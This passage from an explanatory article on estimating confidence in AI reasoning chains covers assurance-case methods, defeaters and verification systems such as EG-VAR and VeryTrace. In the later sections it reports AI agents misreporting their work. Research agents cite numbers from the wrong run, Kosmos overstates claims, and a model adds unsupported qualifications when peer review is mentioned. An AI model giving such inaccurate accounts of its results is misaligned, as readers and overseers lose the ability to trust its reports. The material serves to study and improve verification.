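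A contained subclaim eliminates only concerns that another subclaim has already eliminated, as when a second round of tests repeats part of the first. The parent claim then gets the highest of the subclaims' confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such subclaims, but the formula gives a cautious figure when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent, such as when a model gives a second opinion on a step it wrote.

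Cumulative subclaims build on one another, so by the chain rule confidence in the parent is the product of their conditional confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby put the three subclaims about cyberattacks in this group. The product is 0.218, excluding the parent's sideclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it exact because the later subclaims are worded to assume that the earlier ones succeeded. It is exact only if the assessors also assumed this when they made their estimates. Barrett and colleagues note that the three activities may share staff and a budget, so success at the first could make success at the others more likely.

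The next table applies each formula to subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|
| Diverse, with independent doubts | 0.997 |
| Contained | 0.90 |
| Partitioned, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Cumulative, with conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third | 0.761 |
| All needed and independent (product) | 0.612 |
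| All needed, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | at least 0.55 |

Classifying the subclaims can therefore matter more than estimating their confidences accurately. An analyst who calls two arguments diverse when both rely on the same table will get a confidence close to 1, with no warning.

### Bayesian networks

For the dependencies that fit none of these patterns, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. This is a graph of uncertain quantities, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. Software then calculates how observing one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. Their example is a program that has passed its tests, where the program and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, both come from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore make the program wrong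 and also cause the tests to miss the fault.

Something similar can happen when a model writes both code and tests after reading a task once. Suppose it understands the task with probability 0.90 and, if it does, writes a correct program with probability 0.95. Correct programs always pass. Wrong programs pass with probability 0.10 if the model understood the task and 0.80 if it didn't, because the tests then contain the same misunderstanding. A program that passes is correct with probability 0.91. If someone who understood the task wrote the tests, so that every wrong program passed with probability 0.10, that probability would rise to 0.98.

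Software can't derive such a network from the argument alone, because the argument does not record that the program and the tests have a common source. Someone who knows about the common source has to add it.

### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. Every parent claim has to follow deductively from its subclaims and sideclaim. If the subclaims only make the parent likely, the step is either a fallacy or lacks a premise, and whoever wrote the argument has to repair it. Reviewers also look for doubts that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the numbers last and use them mainly for comparison, for example to find the weakest part of an argument or to decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. In 2024, they wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance".

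In the irrigation chain, a reviewer following this order would raise the farmer's choice of plots before anyone assigned the interpretation a reliability of 0.76. In a chain of thousands of steps, though, the reviewer would often have to be another model, so "sound" would mean only that the step had passed a check with its own false acceptance rate.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such proposals. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one uses weighted averages. Where possible, they reproduced each proposal's published example, then changed its inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no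 example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for such changes.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Someone judging whether engineers have eliminated a hazard might assign 0.8 to "yes", 0.1 to "no" and 0.1 to "either", which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Various rules then combine such judgments across several pieces of evidence.

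In six of the methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for others. One is a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, which averages over hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, and got a belief of 0.80 that the system was safe. They then supposed that the formal proof about one hazard had started from the wrong premises, and lowered the belief for that hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall belief fell only to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable under the method.

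Three methods gave different results when analysts divided the same hazards differently. In the same example, suppose they treat 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence. The hazard with the failed proof is then one of three instead of one of 21, and the average falls from 0.77 to 0.56. Graydon and Holloway print 0.08, apparently because they divided the new total by 21 instead of 3, but the smaller drop to 0.56 still shows that regrouping the hazards changes the result.

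Three other methods also had faults. In a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method's rating of a hazard list was based partly on whether information existed about its authors' competence. A list written by two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could therefore receive a very high rating.

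Methods that multiply confidence values can fail in the opposite direction. In a method by Cyra and Górski, high confidence or better about each of 20 hazards produced "very low confidence" in the system. Certainty about 19 hazards and almost no evidence about the last produced the same rating. A single rating for the whole system doesn't show whether the problem is many small doubts or one large gap, which need different responses.

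Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the methods worked, and found one experiment and one survey. In the experiment, 31 master's students assessed simple arguments, and the researchers used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The remaining support consisted of worked examples and appeals to the underlying theory. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Until such tests are done, they argue, a number may be riskier than a verbal judgment because it looks more precise than it is.

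### What the reply answers

Bloomfield and Rushby say these counterexamples don't affect their new method. They are clearly right about the network by Zhao and colleagues, because their method multiplies confidence that the hazards have been eliminated by confidence in the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. If the first confidence is 0.90, the result is 0.899 when the second is 0.999, and 0.0009 when the second is 0.001.

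Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the problem of hidden evidence by saying that reviewers would reject a hazard with a failed proof before anyone calculated a number. This works for a serious gap that someone has noticed, but not for a moderate doubt. Suppose reviewers accept 20 hazards as under control, 19 with a confidence of 0.99 and one with 0.80. The equally weighted average is 0.98, yet the probability that all 20 are under control is at most 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to help people find such weak subclaims, but it will do so only if people read the figures for individual subclaims as well as the figure for the top-level claim.

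The reply about dividing hazards is less convincing. Two subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725, but replacing the first with ten subclaims at 0.95 raises the average to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true when the evidence is divided too, but an analyst can split a hazard in ten and cite the same evidence for each part. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weights are a better remedy, because the average stays at 0.725 if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace.

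The reply does not address the lack of validation. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their method with assumed numbers and have no experiment or accident record to show that its figures are accurate. In a revised version from March 2026, however, they recommend it only as an addition to the main criteria, which are logical soundness and the search for doubts.

Practitioners seem to have similar priorities. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Their most common methods for gaining confidence were review by colleagues, recorded doubts and checklists. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 interviewees viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The interviewers recruited participants from their professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the field.

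### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, all of which could apply to the irrigation chain. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a second trial that found no gain. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that the table holds last year's yields. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as the possibility that the farmer used the new schedule on the best land.

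In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the conclusion. Good evidence elsewhere doesn't offset this. If investigation refutes the defeater, the argument stands, and later readers can see from the record how someone resolved the doubt. If investigation confirms it, the case's authors have to change the argument or the system, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small risks can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from an analysis tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

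A confirmed defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than false, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails. The exception is what Bloomfield and Rushby call an exact defeater, which negates the claim itself, so confirming it shows that the claim is false.

Numbers can help a team decide which defeater to investigate first. In the cyberattack example, one defeater is that earlier attacks of new types went undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. They combine this gain with the chance that the defeater is correct and the effort of investigating it into a priority score, which is higher for the first defeater. The chances (0.75 and 0.65) are much larger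 than the gains (0.08 and 0.03), so they dominate the score unless the team adjusts the weights.

A defeater is often more useful than a probability to someone deciding what to do next. A reliability of 0.76 for the irrigation interpretation could reflect noisy yields, a biased choice of plots or a general distrust of the model. The defeater "the farmer may have chosen the plots" shows which record to check and which claims depend on it, even if nobody can estimate how likely the defeater is.

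Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to report confidence as the number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, out of all those recorded. Resolving eight out of ten does not mean the claim has a probability of 0.8, since one of the remaining two may be serious enough to defeat it. The score also depends on how many trivial doubts someone wrote down. Researchers disagree about whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

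A list of defeaters contains only the doubts that someone thought of, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the developer's organization look for defeaters. For the same reason, the model that wrote a chain of reasoning should not be the only source of doubts about it.

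## Labelling claims by provenance, with one chain worked through

A long argument is easier to check if each claim has a label showing where it came from. Two systems from mid-2026 track this while a model reasons. EG-VAR publishes an answer only if a proof derives it from recorded tool results. VeryTrace recalculates the parts of an argument that a program can handle and has a language model judge the rest.

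### Proofs that start from tool results

A proof assistant's axioms are normally mathematical, so it can't establish anything about wheat yields or populations. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, which overcomes this limitation by turning tool results into axioms. Whenever a tool returns a value, an ordinary program records the query, the source and the result, and adds the result to a Lean file as an axiom. The language model can use these axioms in a proof but can't add its own.

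Suppose someone asks which crater in a table has the largest diameter. EG-VAR works through four stages:

1. It starts from a formal goal, which is to name a crater and prove that its diameter is the largest in the table.
2. The model asks a tool for the row with the largest diameter. The tool returns a row with 78 under "diameter" and "Cleopatra" under "name".
3. These are facts about cells in a table. A rule called a lift turns them into a claim about craters, on the understanding that the "name" column says which crater each row describes.
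4. The model writes a short proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts the proof, EG-VAR publishes "Cleopatra" with the label Verified. If every attempt fails, it abstains.

Anyone with the Lean file can repeat the last check without running the model again. But they also have to trust the lifts, because a wrong lift can cause a false claim to be labelled Verified. The lifts are written before anyone asks a question, and one table of country populations has 63 of them. A language model drafted them, a second model reviewed them and Lean checked their form, while Ren looked only for recurring faults.

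EG-VAR has four grades of evidence: Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A claim's grade can go down, for example if its source is out of date, but never up. A conclusion therefore can't outrank its weakest premise, so one that relies on a Verified yield and a Plausible statement about the soil is at most Plausible. A model's own guesses can enter only as Plausible or Speculative, so they can't become established facts just because later steps cite them. Ren's tests cover only Verified answers and abstentions, so the accuracy of claims with lower grades is unknown.

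### How often the Verified answers were right

The main test has 120 questions about tables. The table shows how many Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly under different conditions.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Table only, no tools | 107 (89.2%) |
| All tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| Same tools as EG-VAR, no proof | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR with a formal goal prepared in advance | 120 (100%) |
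| EG-VAR with a formal goal written by the model | 101 (84.2%) |

The perfect score shows that the method works when the formal goal is right. Some of its advantage over the same tools without a proof came from the prepared goals. For example, one question was about "which time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude, and the prepared goal specified a date as the answer. Without that goal, the model gave a time of day.

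In ordinary use, the model has to write the goal itself. Under that condition, EG-VAR got fewer answers right than the model did with the same tools but without EG-VAR. Eight of EG-VAR's 19 misses were abstentions or failures to produce an answer. In five others, the model chose a defensible reading of an ambiguous question and recorded its choice, and in two, the benchmark's reference answer was faulty. The remaining four, or 3.3% of all questions, were formalization errors.

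Lean accepted all four, so these wrong answers had the Verified label. One question was about the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, but the model wrote a goal that averaged every company in that industry. Another goal omitted a restriction to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though the model's notes included it. Comparing the notes with the goal would have caught that mistake. EG-VAR published 112 answers, so the error rate among them was 3.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

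The rate given for the stronger Claude Opus model is 1.7%. But Ren reran only the nine questions on which Sonnet had made a formalization error or failed to finish, so the rate is correct only if Opus would make no new errors on the other 111.

A second test used tables with altered values that contradicted what the model had learned in training. With large changes, such as an Italian economy worth $50, Sonnet followed the table on 16 of 20 questions, with or without tools. With changes of 10% to 25%, it followed the table on 10 of 20 without tools and 18 of 20 with them. EG-VAR followed the table every time, as did Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, when it had tools. This suggests that stronger models may be more likely to rely on memory.

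An answer can follow from its source and still be false. In one case, the table listed 12 inhabitants for Egypt and 25 million for Yemen. Sonnet looked up both numbers but still answered, correctly, that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR answered Yemen and labelled the answer Verified. The label means only that the claim follows from the source, so the source needs its own reliability estimate.

All these questions concern a single table, and 88% need only one piece of evidence. They therefore barely test EG-VAR on chains.

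### Typed steps with two kinds of check

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, accept weaker guarantees in order to cover more kinds of reasoning. Their system translates a model's written solution into steps of four types:

| Type of step | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | Takes a premise from the problem | A language model |
| Compute | Changes a quantity by a formula | A program, which recalculates the result |
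| Deduce | Draws a claim from named premises by a stated rule | A language model |
| Conclude | Gives the final answer | A language model |

A program also checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, and that the solution respects any constraint the program can evaluate, such as a robot never entering a blocked square. If any check fails, the system reports the faulty step and the reason to the model, which then revises its solution, for up to five rounds.

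The translation has two stages. One model lists the facts, assumptions and constraints in the problem without seeing the solution, and a second model uses that list to translate the solution. With a single stage, the translator might leave out a constraint that the solution violates. Separating the stages is less effective against convenient additions, because the second model may still add assumptions it finds in the solution.

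The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the solutions and also did the translating and judging. In Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method, the model writes questions to test its own draft.

| Problems | No checks | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 competition mathematics | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
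| Working out family relationships from a story | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The gain in robot planning is the most convincing because it comes from 300 trials. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the rise from 83.3% to 90.0% means two more problems solved. VeryTrace also raised Llama-3.3-70B's planning score from 9% to 36%, but the stronger Qwen model did the checking, which probably explains part of the improvement.

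The program contributed more in some subjects than in others. It could recalculate 81% of the computations in mathematics but only 3% in the family stories, where VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with a language model's judgment, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems and hardly changed on the smallest. Merging the two translation stages lowered accuracy on small planning problems from 95% to 88% and made little difference in the other subjects.

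On grade-school problems from ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 9. That factor probably doesn't hold in subjects where a language model does nearly all the checking. The final verdict is "valid" in either case, so a reader also needs the list of step types.

### Accuracy by kind of statement

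Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers, then writes reports that link every statement to code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the linked code or papers.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
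| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that only 19 statements were syntheses, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think the result was weak because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant findings as scientifically important. Evaluators also found that it overstated its claims. *When AI Does Science*, a separate 2025 audit of Kosmos in radiation biology, found that one of three hypotheses held up, while the others failed or had mixed support.

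*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more recent failure of interpretation. An agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no usable signals existed. That conclusion does not follow from a few failed attempts, even if the agent ran every experiment correctly. The expert who reviewed the agent's paper gave it the lowest possible score.

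Novel claims, meaning those that go beyond the source, also did worse in *AnalysisBank* (2026), which had a person check claims in AI-written financial reports. With the stronger of two models, the source contradicted 4.7% of all the system's claims and 9.4% of its novel ones. But 61% to 69% of novel claims could not be checked from the source alone, so more of them may have been wrong.

Accuracy figures for interpretations also depend on the grader. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded an agent's claims about measurements of quantum devices and disagreed on 51 of 145 items. One lowered the grade when the data were poor, while the other graded the reasoning and noted the caveat the agent should have included.

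### Real numbers from the wrong run

A sentence can misreport a number that came from a real computation. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numbers in papers that AI agents had written for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out follow-up research to a published paper. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. The agents' files did not support 53 of the remaining 211.

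Of the 53 unsupported numbers, six were missing from the files and 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that such misattributed numbers make up 81% of unsupported ones. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

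Searching the files for the reported value is therefore a poor check, and it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A better checker compares the words around the number in the paper with those around it in the file. It also tests whether slightly different, made-up numbers would match just as well. It certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) had the right source. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest also had the right source.

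The label on a tool-computed claim should identify the run and the quantity as well as the value. Labels also need to distinguish "not verified" from "refuted", because a failed proof attempt does not refute a step.

### A budget for ten steps

Suppose the agency now wants to know whether the new irrigation schedule would raise yields on other farms in the region. The model's argument has ten steps, whose reliabilities are invented for this example. The table lists the steps in the same way as the uncertainty budget for the yield measurement, with doubts in place of standard uncertainties.

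| Step | Provenance | Reliability | Share of total doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the yields | Tool-computed | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| 2. Fetch the record of how the agency assigned the plots | Tool-computed | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| 3. Calculate the gain, 0.40 tonnes per hectare | Tool-computed | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| 4. Calculate its standard uncertainty, 0.12 | Tool-computed | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| 5. With random assignment, the difference of averages is unbiased | Formally checked | 0.99 | 3.3% |
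| 6. The formula for the uncertainty of a difference is right | Formally checked | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 7. A normally distributed error rarely exceeds three standard uncertainties | Formally checked | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 8. The record shows that chance decided the assignment | Model-generated, scored | 0.95 | 16.7% |
| 9. The errors are close enough to normal | Model-generated, scored | 0.95 | 16.7% |
| 10. The schedule would also raise yields on the other farms | Model-generated, unchecked | 0.85 | 50% |

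If the steps are independent, the chain reliability R is the product:

0.995⁴ × 0.99³ × 0.95² × 0.85 = 0.73

The doubts add up to 0.30, so without independence R could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85.

The next table shows what different improvements would achieve. It also gives the conclusion's grade under EG-VAR's rule, assuming the tool results and lemmas count as Verified, the scored steps as Plausible and the unchecked interpretation as Speculative.

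| Change | Product | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | Speculative |
| Make all four tool steps certain | 0.74 | Speculative |
| Make all three lemmas certain | 0.75 | Speculative |
| Raise both scored steps to 0.99 | 0.79 | Speculative |
| Check the interpretation and raise it to 0.95 | 0.82 | Plausible |

More work on the proofs would be almost useless here, but even an imperfect check of the last step would help. Passing a check that accepts 95% of correct interpretations and 28% of wrong ones would be enough to raise confidence in an interpretation from 0.85 to 0.95.

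Suppose one model translated all three lemmas and may have misunderstood a definition they share, so the lemmas are either all correct or all wrong. If each still has a reliability of 0.99, the probability that all three are correct is 0.99 instead of 0.97, and the product rises to 0.74. Sharing a translator is not an advantage in itself, since each lemma is as likely to be wrong as before.

Dependence among the model-generated steps could matter more. If steps 8 and 9 failed only when the interpretation also failed, R would be 0.81.

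The result is most sensitive to the 0.85 for the interpretation, which is also the hardest figure to justify. If the interpretation were only as reliable as Kosmos's syntheses, at 57.9%, R would fall to 0.50. Across the full range for those syntheses, 34% to 80%, R would run from 0.29 to 0.68. These figures may be slightly too low, because some of the syntheses may have been wrong due to earlier errors that the chain already counts.

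### What grades lose and numbers hide

The grade in the table stays the same until someone checks the interpretation, so it shows which check is most urgent. It also doesn't require anyone to invent a probability for an untested step. But it ignores the number of steps. A conclusion that needs 100 Verified steps is still graded Verified, even though the product of their reliabilities is only 0.37 if each is 0.99. The weakest-premise rule corresponds to the upper Fréchet bound.

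A system could correct this by recording the sum of the steps' doubts along with the grade. If Verified meant a reliability of at least 0.95, a conclusion could keep the label with at most five steps of 0.99 reliability, unless there was evidence about how the steps depend on one another.

Independent support also doesn't raise a claim's grade. Two separate arguments with a reliability of 0.85 each would have a combined reliability of 0.98 if their errors were independent, but two Plausible arguments still give a Plausible conclusion. The benefit is that a model can't raise the grade of a weak claim by restating it in different words.

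A single number also doesn't show which steps are weakest. Ten model-generated steps with a reliability of 0.969 each have a product of 0.73, the same as the irrigation chain. In the irrigation chain, a reviewer with an hour should check the last step. In the other chain, no single check would help much, since making one step certain would raise the product only to 0.75.

The number also doesn't show how well each input is known. An audit of translations might support the 0.99 for the lemmas, but the 0.85 for the interpretation is a guess. If the interpretation's reliability were 0.60, R would be 0.51. Lowering each lemma to 0.97 would reduce R only to 0.69. Reporting 0.73 without this range would make the guess look like a measurement.

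Finally, neither a grade nor a product accounts for premises that the model never wrote down. Suppose the other farms have less water in summer than the trial plots did. If the chain contains no claim about water, there is no step to grade, so the confidence in the conclusion won't reflect this difference.

### Reporting the result

Careful wording is a poor substitute for labels, because a "may" in a model's report could reflect the prompt as much as the evidence. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from scientific papers. When the request mentioned peer review, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words to paragraphs analysing results, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked only to polish the text, it added almost none. Two doctoral students who compared a sample with the full papers judged most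 of the added qualifications redundant, but found that most of the claims the model withdrew had been overstated.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) restricts interpretation to blocks labelled "AI-Interpretation" and requires every claim outside them to cite a figure, a table or the dataset's statistics. In the irrigation report, steps 8, 9 and 10 would all go in such blocks, even though a model has scored steps 8 and 9.

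*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) proposes measuring how many claims have linked evidence, whether those links are sound, whether the report discloses contradictions, and how much effort an audit takes. The first measure can mislead on its own. Nine of the ten irrigation steps have a proof, a tool record or a score behind them, but the tenth accounts for half the doubt.

The report should also come with the logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden faults in the methods of AI-written research. With only the manuscript, the auditors were right 53.7% of the time, which is little better than guessing. With records of the work, they were right 81.5% of the time.

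Readers also need to know whether a probability refers to the argument or to its conclusion. A useful summary for the agency might read:

> The new schedule would probably raise yields on the region's other farms. In the trial it raised them by 0.40 ± 0.24 tonnes per hectare. The argument has ten steps, and we estimate a 73% chance that all of them are correct. Half the doubt is about whether the trial plots resemble the other farms. Nobody has checked this, and our 85% for that step is a guess. If it were 60%, the figure for the whole argument would be 51%. Comparing the other farms' soil and water supply with those of the trial plots would reduce the doubt most. One model translated all three lemmas, so the translations may share an error. The model made no other comparisons of yields. The attached files contain the proofs, the tool logs and the model's scores.
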